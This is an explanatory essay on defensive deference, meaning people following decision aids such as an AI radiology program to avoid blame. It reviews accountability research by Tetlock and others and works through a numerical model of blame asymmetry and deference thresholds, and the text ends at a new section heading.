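# Audience expectations and defensive deference to decision aids under accountability

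## Accountability, decision aids and defensive deference

Defensive deference means following a system's advice because doing so is easier to defend afterwards, rather than because one believes the advice is right in the case at hand. Psychologists who study accountability and engineers who study automation have both observed it. Hospitals, courts, airlines and employers give their staff automated advice and hold them accountable for the result, usually hoping that this will make them check the advice before deciding, but sometimes it makes them less likely to check.

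Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest X-ray that an AI program has marked "abnormal". She thinks the spot is a blood vessel crossing a rib, and without the program she would send the patient home. But the hospital keeps the program's result in the patient's file. If she orders a CT scan and it shows nothing, hardly anyone will ask why she ordered it. If she doesn't order one and a tumour turns up a year later, a lawyer can find in the file a warning that she ignored. So she orders the scan. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, based an experiment on this situation, assuming that agreeing with a recorded AI result carries less liability risk.

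The program is a decision aid, a system that gives a person a prediction, alert or recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. Sending the patient home would have been an override, a decision that departs from the aid's recommendation. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to others who can reward or punish. These others are called the audience or the evaluators, and here they are a department head, the patient and perhaps a court. The expectation can be mistaken and still affect the decision, as when the radiologist fears a lawsuit that no lawyer would bring.

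### Three reasons for following an aid

An observer sees only that the radiologist did what the program recommended. Her reason could have been any of three.

She may have believed the program was right. If she knows it detects tumours she tends to miss, she can sensibly give its result more weight than her own impression.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it (an error of commission), or to miss a problem and fail to act because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates commission with a 1992 flight-simulator experiment. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied, while 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same error. The paper illustrates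 omission with a pilot on autopilot who misses a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows it plainly.

Or she may have checked, disagreed, and followed the aid anyway because agreement was easier to defend, which is defensive deference. It gives her cover, or protection from blame, because she can say she followed a recommendation or rule. An aid that flags nothing can also give cover. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow on an image marked "normal" may let it pass for the same reason. To an observer, this looks like an error of omission, even though she saw the shadow.

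Skipping the check can be a reasoned choice, which makes it easy to confuse with the defensive kind. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a simple model of a person who can either accept the aid's answer or work the problem out alone. Let *a* be the probability that the aid is right and *h* the probability that the person would be right. A correct answer earns *g*, a wrong one costs *b*, and working the problem out costs an effort *c*. Accepting is worth *ag* − (1 − *a*)*b* on average. Working it out is worth *hg* − (1 − *h*)*b* − *c*. The person accepts when the former is at least as large as the latter, which simplifies to:

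*a* ≥ *h* − *c*/(*g* + *b*)

If a right answer adds 1 to the person's payoff, a wrong one subtracts 1 and the effort subtracts 0.2, the person will accept an aid that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than their own work. This model has no audience, and the penalty for a wrong answer is *b* however the person arrived at it, whereas defensive deference depends on the penalty being smaller when the person followed the aid. The remedies also differ, because quicker checking would change the behaviour of someone who is saving effort but would do little for the radiologist, who has already looked.

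Excessive trust is harder to distinguish from fear of blame when people do look at the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues separate weak automation bias, in which users never consult the evidence against the aid, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. They attribute the strong form to excessive trust, in which the user treats the system as the higher authority. A person who fears blame can behave identically given the same evidence, but the overtrusting person thinks the aid is right.

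Defensive deference is a kind of defensive decision, which Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) define in *C. Y. A.* as choosing a second-best option that protects oneself over the option one believes is best for the organisation or client. Their standard example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires consultants to have someone to blame if it fails. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. About 80% admitted to at least one, and 17% to five or more. Because the managers were reporting their own motives, these figures are weak evidence of exact rates, though people seem more likely to under-report defensive decisions than to invent them.

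In the survey, defensive decisions were more common in teams that reacted to failure by looking for someone to blame. A survey cannot show that blame caused the defensiveness, but a later scenario experiment with 315 managers, *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), gives some causal support. Managers made more defensive choices when psychological safety, the shared belief that the team will not punish people for admitting mistakes, was low, unless their leader seemed authentic. Neither study looked specifically at decision aids, but people evidently make other decisions to protect themselves from blame, so it is plausible that they defer to decision aids for the same reason.

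### Why people expected accountability to help

A good deal of evidence supports the ordinary view that people take more care when they have to explain themselves. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review laboratory work on process accountability, which means answering for how one reached a decision rather than how it turned out. Compared with people held accountable for outcomes, those held accountable for process were less prone to keep investing in failing projects, gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly. Outcome accountability can also help. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different forms of accountability or to none, and found that the accountable forecasters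 were more accurate.

In a study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis of the data, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) followed this up with students on a simulated flight task. Making the students answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, lowered the rate of automation bias. In both cases the students were accountable for doing well, and nothing suggested that an evaluator would be pleased to see them agree with the computer.

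The same limit applies to more recent work with generative AI. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six scenario experiments with 1,370 participants. In one of them, participants played marketing staff who had to accept or reject four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some participants were told to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others were told that a basic check would do and that no manager would review the posts. Those who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, a tendency to neglect checking, and the more complacent participants were more likely to accept the false posts. Feeling accountable had no separate effect on acceptance. This is decent evidence that holding people accountable for checking leads them to check. But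 because the instructions made clear that the manager wanted checking, accountability gave participants little reason to deliberately do anything else.

### The puzzle

Patil and colleagues note that most laboratory studies of process accountability deliberately do not tell participants which procedures their evaluators consider good. The safest course is then to reason in a way that would satisfy almost anyone, which tends to mean reasoning well. In organisations, by contrast, new staff usually soon learn what the supervisor likes to see in a file. Patil and colleagues argue that when people know the norm, having to justify their process may only encourage them to conform to it, even when the approved practice is poor. This prediction follows from a theory that Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989). According to the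 theory, people lean towards an audience's views when they know them and think up objections to their own position when they do not.

*Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports an experiment in which expecting to justify a prediction had opposite effects on two groups of advertising agency staff. In a simulated meeting about 12 advertisements, staff first judged the ads privately, then saw market research, then predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Some expected to have to justify their predictions. Compared with colleagues who did not, they gave the research more weight if they were account or research staff, whose superiors favour numbers, and less if they were creative staff, whose superiors favour empathy and personal judgment.

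The result applies to decision aids only by analogy, because market research is not an automated recommendation. The accountable staff did more than try to please their audience. They paid close attention to the research, and when the research was a poor guide, they relied more on their own judgment. They also became more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. But greater care alone does not easily explain why accountability moved the two departments in opposite directions.

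Something similar could happen with algorithms. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often brings more effort and better decisions, but that guessing at a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. The radiologist's response to accountability therefore depends largely on what she thinks her department head will ask. If she expects to be asked whether she looked carefully, she can protect herself by doing so, but if she expects to be asked why she went against the program, it is safer to agree with it. Her contract may describe her professional responsibility in the same words in either case.

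### When deference improves the decision

Defensive deference can serve patients better than independent judgment when the aid is more accurate than the person using it. Suppose that an aid gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, that a person working alone gets 80 right, and that they disagree on 20. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the aid must be right in 15 of those 20 cases and the person in 5. Someone who follows the aid in all 20 out of fear makes 90 correct decisions across the 100 cases, while someone who overrides it in all 20 makes 80.

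Such cases are plausible. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a setting in which nearly every judge could have made better decisions by always following the algorithm. In the paper's own experiment, participants completed 50 rounds of image classification with AI recommendations and were paid only for accuracy. Concern about how others would see their use of AI reduced that use by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy by 2.7 points. Slightly more deference would have improved their accuracy, whatever the motive for it.

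A person who defers defensively gets the remaining 5 cases wrong. Someone who could tell when their doubts were sound would override the aid in those 5, follow it in the other 15, and get 95 right. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes it to mean distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the distinction. It treats over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Fear of blame does not help people tell the two kinds of advice apart, and it can stop them from acting when they can. If staff never override the aid, their employer also loses one way it might learn, over time, where the aid goes wrong.

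### What a test would have to measure

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe whether a person followed the aid and whether the aid was right, but not the person's motive. Override rates do not reveal the motive either. To identify defensive deference, a researcher needs to measure three things for the same decision: what the person privately believes is best, what the person does when evaluators can see it, and how much blame the person expects for wrongly following the aid and for wrongly overriding it.

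Existing designs supply parts of a test for defensive deference. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) recorded the initial judgment, the AI's recommendation and the final decision of 200 participants in a price-classification task, so they could distinguish people who dropped a wrong answer for right advice from people who dropped a right answer for wrong advice. They also asked how far participants held the AI responsible, and those who shifted more responsibility to it adopted more wrong recommendations. This comes close to measuring blame, but holding the AI responsible is different from expecting one's boss to do so. Participants may also have changed their answers because the advice persuaded them. Ruling that out would require a second judgment, given in confidence after seeing the advice.

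The private question should ask which decision participants think is better, all things considered, and not just whether they think the aid is right. The radiologist may think a tumour very unlikely and still order the scan for the patient's sake, because a missed cancer is much worse than a needless scan. She defers defensively only if she thinks sending the patient home is the better decision overall and orders the scan anyway. The strongest design would keep the case, the aid and the effort of checking the same, and randomly vary only what participants believe their evaluators want. If participants are deferring defensively, their visible choices should change while their private judgments stay the same, and the choices should change most among people who expect the largest difference in blame.

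Asking participants for their private judgments can change how they respond to the aid. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who have committed themselves to a position tend to defend it, so a participant who has just written "no scan needed" may be less willing to follow the aid than a radiologist on an ordinary working day. In their experiment, the researchers promised participants that no one could trace their written thoughts to them, and varied whether people wrote before or after taking a stand. Varying the order is one way to measure the effect of asking.

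In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that people sometimes move towards an audience's views deliberately and sometimes quite unconsciously. He also described "elastic-band shifts", in which people return to their earlier views once the audience has gone. If researchers ask for private judgments only before the evaluation, they may record such people as persuaded. Asking again after the audience has gone would identify those who return to their earlier views, but would miss anyone who had by then come to believe what was convenient.

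## The acceptability heuristic and judging for a known audience

The idea that people lean towards the known views of their audience comes from Philip Tetlock's social contingency model. Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, offered the model as a complement to laboratory research on judgment, which had mostly studied people with nobody to answer to. He suggested thinking of the decision-maker as a politician who must keep a constituency's approval.

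### The social contingency model

The model assumes that people want the approval and respect of those they answer to and, other things being equal, prefer to gain them with as little mental effort as possible. How they seek approval and respect depends on whether they know what the audience thinks and whether they have already committed themselves.

Someone who knows the audience's view and has not yet committed to a position can use what Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic, which means adopting the position the audience is likely to accept without weighing the alternatives. If the radiologist's department head has often said that the program detects more than his staff do, she needs to see only the word "abnormal" to know which decision he will accept.

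If he is new and has never mentioned the program, she can't take this shortcut. She may then turn to preemptive self-criticism, thinking through objections in advance because she doesn't know which ones he will raise. She asks herself how she would answer someone who thought the scan was a waste of money, and how she would answer someone who thought the warning was decisive, and she has to look at the image again to answer either.

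She may also sign the report and send the patient home before she learns that anyone will review the case. The model then predicts that most of her thinking will go into reasons why she was right. Tetlock called this retrospective rationality in 1985, and later work calls it defensive bolstering. In an experiment by Fox and Staw that Tetlock cites, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. This part of the evidence is less secure than it once looked, because a later team failed to replicate a similar finding by Simonson and Staw, as Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*.

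Sluga uses the example of a loan officer to explain why it matters when people learn that their decision will be reviewed. The officer assesses an application, approves it, and then keeps receiving news about the borrower. An officer who learns about the review before assessing the application can still assess it differently, but one who learns about it after approving the loan can only explain the approval.

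A person may combine these strategies by guessing at the audience's position, moving towards it, and also preparing for objections. But in one of Tetlock's experiments from 1983, people largely used one or the other. Those who expected to talk to someone with known liberal or conservative views moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know the other person's views kept their positions but thought about the issues in more complex ways.

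### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues tested the three predictions together in 1989. Their 325 participants gave opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Members of one group believed that nobody could trace their answers. The other three groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. One of these groups knew nothing about that person's views, one had heard that the person was consistently liberal, and one had heard that the person was consistently conservative.

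Participants also wrote down their private thoughts on each issue, some before stating their attitudes and others afterwards. All of them knew about the audience before doing either. They stated their attitudes on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good), and the accountable participants knew that their conversation partner would see these ratings.

Trained coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a measure of how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well they connect them. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric scored 1. One who thought some crimes warranted it but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how the considerations affect each other, and nobody reached the maximum of 7.

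The table gives the averages across the four issues. Higher attitude scores are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, stated first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, attitude stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

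Among participants who wrote first, those expecting a liberal were 0.69 points more liberal than the group with no audience, and those expecting a conservative were 0.43 points more conservative. These shifts are modest on a scale whose ends are six points apart, but the participants risked at most an awkward conversation. Most of the participants were already liberal, and Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the political mood around the study made people less willing to move to the right.

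An audience with unknown views raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05 among those who wrote first. The increase was statistically significant on three of the four issues, with a similar trend on tuition. This supports preemptive self-criticism, but their thinking was still fairly simple, since an average of about 2 lies between seeing one side of an issue and recognising a second.

After stating their attitudes, accountable participants wrote simpler thoughts (average complexity between 1.32 and 1.47) than unaccountable participants did (1.64). This is the defensive bolstering the model predicts. Stating an attitude did not produce it alone, since unaccountable participants wrote thoughts of about the same complexity whether they wrote before or after stating theirs.

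### Whether conformity is effortless

The order of the two tasks also tested how the acceptability heuristic works. If people shift their views towards an audience's automatically, they need only know that the other person is liberal, so they should shift whether or not they have had time to think. But if they shift because they imagine how a liberal would see the issue, they should shift more after several minutes of thought.

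The shift appeared only among participants who wrote first. Those who stated their attitudes straight away gave nearly the same ratings whichever audience they expected, and the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues had not expected this, and concluded that the shifts came largely from trying to understand the other person's perspective.

The content of the private thoughts fits this explanation. Participants who wrote first and expected a liberal listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 in the group with no audience. Those expecting a conservative listed 1.49 liberal and 0.93 conservative thoughts. Adjusting statistically for these thoughts reduced the audience's effect on attitudes but did not eliminate it. So people facing a known audience thought in no more complex a way than usual, although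 their thoughts leaned more toward the audience's views.

This is good evidence against a purely automatic response, but weaker evidence that perspective-taking caused the shift. Writing first gave people both more time and an occasion to think, and a comparison group that spent the same time on an unrelated task would have separated the two. The statistical adjustment has a similar weakness, because a participant who had already decided to agree with a liberal might have listed liberal thoughts to have something to say.

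If perspective-taking does cause such shifts, it could turn defensive deference into sincere agreement. If the radiologist spends five minutes imagining why her department head trusts the program, she may come to trust it too. Her decision would still depend on her audience, but she would sincerely believe the scan was the better choice when she ordered it.

### When accountability improves judgment

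A decade later, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. It concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, be more interested in how people reasoned than in any particular result, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

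For the radiologist, such an audience might be an experienced colleague who told her in advance that he would review a random sample of her cases and has never told her his opinion of the program. A hospital lawyer who gets involved after a complaint would meet hardly any of these conditions.

An experiment by Tetlock supports the requirement to tell people in advance. Participants who read evidence from a murder trial gave too much weight to what they read first, and accountability corrected this only when they learned of it before reading the evidence. Legitimacy matters because people can also react against an audience. *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017) quotes the review's warning that people who sense an illegitimate attempt to influence their beliefs may assert their own views more vigorously or stop engaging with the task. Staff who think management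 has no right to prescribe a program might therefore override it more often when management is watching.

Even with a suitable audience, accountability corrects only some kinds of error. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, it reduces bias only when people neglect relevant information or do not attend to their own reasoning. A radiologist who has never seen a particular rare tumour will not learn what it looks like by trying harder.

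Extra effort can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grades of a fictional student called Robert. Some were told only how many hours he studied each week (3 or 31). Others were also given details that a separate group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis a few times a month and that his friends considered him honest. Irrelevant details tend to pull people's predictions towards the average, and accountability made this worse. Accountable participants also responded more strongly to additional relevant information, so caution alone does not explain the result. They used more of the information they were given but got no better at telling which parts were useful.

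A decision aid can be the most useful item in a file. A conscientious person who expects questions from an unknown audience might still give weight to details that predict nothing, and so rely less on the aid's good advice. Preemptive self-criticism would then lead to more overrides and worse decisions, though Tetlock and Boettger did not test this with an aid.

### Blame for changing the status quo

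People can sometimes guess what an evaluator would blame them for without knowing his opinion on the issue. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked participants whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied its benefits, the risk of serious side effects, and whether it was already on sale. Participants tolerated risk least when they felt accountable for the decision and the drug was not yet on sale. If an unapproved drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more lives than it took.

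Tetlock and Boettger explain this by two tendencies that reinforce each other. People give losses more weight than equal gains (loss aversion). They also try to avoid blame, and those harmed by a new drug form a group that can blame the person who approved it. Tetlock and Boettger hesitate to call the result a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can look reasonable in another.

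The same accountable participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways. In the 1989 opinion experiment, people thought in more complex ways when their audience was unknown, which looked like a sign of open-mindedness, but here complex thought accompanied delay and buck-passing. So people who think hard about a decision may still be motivated by self-protection.

A preference for the status quo could push someone who uses a decision aid toward either following it or overriding it. In a department where everyone follows the program, a radiologist who overrides it departs from normal practice and can be blamed if the override harms a patient. If the department installed the program only last week, following it against the radiologist's own reading may be the departure. The experiment doesn't establish which way the preference would push, and the answer also depends on how serious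 it is to override the program wrongly compared with following it wrongly.

### Independence, conformity and deviation

People do not always give way to an audience whose preferences they know. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) primed participants to think either about getting along with others or about being accurate, and then gave them a business decision. Participants learned that a member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was a poor one. Only some expected to explain their decision to this person. Participants who were both accountable and primed for accuracy made better and more independent decisions. Quinn and Schlenker consider conformity the usual result of accountability when people mainly want to get along.

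This limit on the acceptability heuristic fits the radiologist fairly well, since doctors presumably have some wish to get the diagnosis right. But a priming exercise a few minutes before a single decision is very different from years of working under the same department head, and doctors will usually want both to be accurate and to gain approval.

Judgments also depend on whether the audience asks about process or outcomes. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017), participants had to learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect cues. Process accountability encouraged sticking too closely to the rules (excessive conformity), and outcome accountability encouraged straying too far from them (excessive deviation).

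In two further studies in the same paper, group norms that focused people on themselves reduced the effect of process accountability on excessive conformity, while norms that focused them on others reduced the effect of outcome accountability on excessive deviation. The same formal accountability system can therefore have different effects in a team that values individual judgment and in one that values fitting in. Whether conformity does harm depends partly on how good the prescribed rule is.

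These are perhaps the closest of the general accountability experiments to the use of a decision aid, because a prescribed rule and a recommendation both supply an answer that someone else has endorsed. An older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Patil and colleagues describe in a 2014 review, fits the same pattern. The experimenters told participants which rule to use in a prediction task, and those held accountable for accuracy were less likely to use it, apparently because they were looking for something better.

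Chang and colleagues ran a ten-month forecasting tournament in which all of the accountable forecasters had the same guidelines for good forecasting. Those who answered for their accuracy outperformed those who answered for how well they had followed the guidelines, and the gap grew over time. Chang and colleagues had predicted this partly because following standard practice gives people an excuse when a forecast fails, but they did not measure whether forecasters were looking for one. Their guidelines were also deliberately loose, with advice such as looking for comparable past events, whereas a decision aid that gives a yes or a no leaves much less room for interpretation.

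### From opinions to decision aids

In the 1989 experiment, the audience had a view on the issue being judged, such as whether capital punishment was wrong. The radiologist's department head has no view on whether this patient has a tumour, but he may have a view on the aid, on which outcomes are most important to avoid, or on the procedure his staff should follow. He would reward different behaviour depending on which of these views he held.

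If the man reviewing the radiologist's decisions trusts the program, the radiologist's safest course is to agree with it on every image. If the reviewer fears missed tumours, it is safest to order a scan whenever the program reports an abnormality, and perhaps also when it reports none but the radiologist has a slight doubt. Fear of the same reviewer would then produce deference on some images and overrides on others. If the reviewer cares most about procedure, he may accept any decision with a written reason in the file, or he may insist on following the department's protocol whatever it requires. A researcher who looked only at images marked "abnormal" could not tell whether the reviewer trusted the program or feared missed tumours, because the radiologist would order the scan in both cases.

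Few evaluators announce these views, so people have to infer them. Several cues are available:

- **How the evaluator asks.** In their 2014 review, Patil and colleagues point out that changing a word or two can turn a request for an explanation into a demand for a defence. "Help us to understand" suggests curiosity, while "justify" suggests that the evaluator already disapproves. They add that researchers have yet to investigate the effects of such signals fully.
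- **Who is asking.** The same review mentions the evaluator's status, and whether people see a sympathetic colleague, a neutral expert or a rival. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, add whether the evaluator tolerates dissent and how strongly he reacts to success and failure. Staff can learn a good deal about this from what happened to the last person who disagreed.
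- **What the organisation evaluates.** In a field study, Patil (2014), in *Systemic incongruity*, found that managers preferred employees who conformed where collectivist values went with process accountability, and employees who deviated where individualist values went with outcome accountability. Where values and accountability pulled in different directions, managers had no discernible preference. An employee who reads the boss's wishes off the system may therefore often be right.
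- **What superiors have rewarded before.** The advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing* gave market research more or less weight depending on what their own department's superiors valued.
- **Official guidance.** A guideline or training course that recommends the aid shows staff which decision the organisation has endorsed in advance.

To get from political opinions to defensive deference, one needs four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

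1. People move their stated positions towards the known views of those they answer to. Tetlock's experiments support this for policy issues, although in 1989 it happened only when people had time to think first.

2. People also conform when the audience has a view about the method and none about the answer. The advertising experiment and the 2017 experiments on rules support this, but neither used automated advice.

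3. People infer what evaluators think of a decision aid from cues like those above, and act on the inference. This is still largely an assumption. The advertising staff knew their superiors' tastes from experience, whereas a department head may not yet have made up his own mind about a new program. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* proposes that teachers will check AI output more carefully if they expect legitimate and competent evaluators to ask about their reasoning. With evaluators who seem punitive or interested only in outcomes, the effect may be weaker or defensive. The paper puts this forward as a prediction.

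4. People follow the aid while privately thinking that another decision would be better. The opinion experiments cannot establish this, and the 1989 results give some reason for doubt, because participants' private thoughts moved towards the audience along with their stated attitudes. Experiments in which evaluators can see whether someone relied on advice come closer to testing it.

Deferring to an aid may take less effort than agreeing with a liberal about nuclear weapons. Participants in 1989 had to work out what a liberal would find persuasive, but the radiologist only has to read one word on a screen. If so, the idea that people use the acceptability heuristic without effort might fit decision aids better than the political opinions Tetlock first used to test it. None of the experiments discussed so far has shown this. A test could repeat the 1989 design with an aid and check whether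 people still move towards the audience's view when they have to decide at once.

Unlike most political opinions, the radiologist's decision may turn out right or wrong a year later, and a department head who praised the program in January can still ask in December why she believed it. She also answers to the patient and possibly to a court, whose expectations may differ from his. Tetlock told Beck that people outside the laboratory have to deal with several audiences at once, and that conformity, self-justification and self-criticism are much harder to tell apart there. So besides knowing what her department head thinks of the program today, she has to guess how each audience would react if she followed it and was wrong, or overrode it and was wrong.

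## A model of blame and the cheaper mistake

A radiologist who expects much more blame for a missed tumour than for an unnecessary scan has a reason to order the scan even when she thinks it is probably unnecessary. A simple model shows how sure she must be that the scan is unnecessary before she overrides a program that has marked the image "abnormal". The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented, but it shows what must be true for accountability to increase deference.

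### The deference threshold

Suppose that a person must either follow an aid or override it, and that exactly one of these choices is right. Let *p* be the person's own probability that the aid is right in this case. Any mistake costs the person *L*, the loss they would feel even if nobody else found out. An audience adds blame, which is *F* for wrongly following the aid and *O* for wrongly overriding it. The strength of accountability is *a*, which is zero for someone who answers to nobody. (In the effort model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, *a* stood for the probability that the aid is right, which is *p* here.)

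Following is wrong with probability 1 − *p* and then costs *L* + *aF*. Overriding is wrong with probability *p* and then costs *L* + *aO*. The person does better to follow when (1 − *p*)(*L* + *aF*) is smaller than *p*(*L* + *aO*), which rearranges to:

*p* > (*L* + *aF*) / (2*L* + *a*(*F* + *O*))

The right-hand side is the deference threshold, the lowest probability that the aid is right at which the person will still follow it.

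Suppose *L* and *F* are 1 and *O* is 4. Someone who answers to nobody has a threshold of 0.50, so they follow the aid whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. At *a* = 1 the threshold falls to 2/7, or about 0.29, and they will follow an aid that they think is only 30% likely to be right. As accountability grows, *L* matters less, and the threshold approaches *F*/(*F* + *O*), or 0.20. The effect reverses if *F* is 4 and *O* is 1. The threshold at *a* = 1 is then about 0.71, and the same person will override an aid that they think is 70% likely to be right.

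| Blame for wrongly following (*F*) | Blame for wrongly overriding (*O*) | Threshold at *a* = 0 | At *a* = 1 | At *a* = 5 | At very large *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In this model, accountability raises deference only when *O* exceeds *F*. The difference between them is the blame asymmetry. If a hospital audits more cases, *a* goes up, but its radiologists may defer more or less, depending on which mistake the auditors treat more harshly.

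With a threshold of 0.29, defensive deference happens only when *p* lies between 0.29 and 0.50. In that range, the person thinks the aid is probably wrong but follows it anyway. Above 0.50 they would follow it even if nobody were watching, and below 0.29 they override it despite the audience. If few cases fall in that range, even a strong fear of blame may barely change the override rate.

The condition that *O* must exceed *F* also assumes that both mistakes matter equally to the person, which is plainly false for the radiologist. Suppose a missed tumour would trouble her nine times as much as a needless scan. With nobody watching, she would follow an "abnormal" result whenever she thought it had more than a 10% chance of being right. Blame of *F* = 1 and *O* = 4 would raise that threshold to about 13% at *a* = 1, because the blame for a missed tumour is only four times the blame for a needless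 scan, while her own concern is nine times as great. Accountability would make her more deferential only if a tumour missed after an override brought more than nine times the blame of a needless scan. It may well do so, since people rarely complain about a clear scan.

### Which mistake brings more blame

There is some legal reason to think that overriding a decision aid is the more dangerous mistake for a doctor. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of liability rules in healthcare, concludes that following the machine appears to be the safer option from a purely legal perspective. A physician in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) similarly said that keeping to institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". But all ten physicians in that study also worried about doctors relying on an AI system without thinking critically, which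 could amount to negligence. They evidently expect some blame for either mistake, and it remains unclear how much more they would face for overriding.

Audiences do seem to punish the same act differently depending on the advice that preceded it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decision-makers more if they had ignored advice to be generous, and less if they had followed advice to be selfish. Selfish advice reduced punishment about as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. This is decent evidence that advice can protect decision-makers, but people may judge deliberate selfishness differently from an honest mistake. Mock-juror experiments on malpractice are closer to the radiologist's situation.

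Evidence also suggests that professionals shift their decisions towards the mistake that causes them less trouble. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied tennis officials after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge calls and the Hawk-Eye camera system could publicly overturn them. Reversing a wrong "in" call normally settled the point. After reversing a wrong "out" call, which had already stopped play, the umpire also had to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and that could start another argument.

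Once players could challenge, officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher than before. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, but within matches, officials also shifted after a public reversal toward calls that would avoid repeating the mistake. They made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they were not deferring to it. They moved their threshold when the relative consequences of the two mistakes changed, and the model assumes that users of decision aids do the same.

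### When checking has no value

Blame can also remove the reason to check. Suppose the radiologist thinks the program has a 70% chance of being right, and a second look at the image may reveal a warning sign that is four times as likely to appear when the program is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the program is right start at 7 to 3. If she finds the sign, they fall to 7 to 12, a probability of about 0.37. With a threshold of 0.50, she would then override the program. With a threshold of 0.29, she would follow it whether or not she found the sign, so she has no reason to look again.

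The check would still help the hospital. Suppose the sign appears in 80% of cases where the program is wrong and 20% of cases where it is right. In 100 cases like this one, following the program every time produces 30 mistakes, while checking every time and overriding whenever the sign appears produces 20. But at *a* = 1, with blame of 1 and 4, her loss is 2 for each mistake made by following and 5 for each made by overriding. Her total loss is therefore 60 if she always follows and 82 if she checks and overrides, because 14 of the 20 mistakes come from overriding. Even a small effort is then enough to make her skip the check.

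If the audience divided the same total blame equally between the two mistakes, at 2.5 each, her loss from either mistake would be 3.5. Checking would then reduce her total loss by 35 over the 100 cases, compared with 10 if she had no audience. People usually hope that accountability will strengthen the incentive to check in this way, and in the model it does as long as the blame is even.

A strong enough warning sign would still change the radiologist's mind. At a threshold of 0.29, the sign would have to be nearly six times more likely when the program is wrong than when it is right. So lopsided blame should discourage routine checks, which seldom find anything decisive, more than it discourages tests that might settle the question. A radiologist who stopped checking because of lopsided blame would seem complacent to a supervisor, but a reminder to be careful wouldn't address her reason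 for not checking.

### Recommendations as reference points

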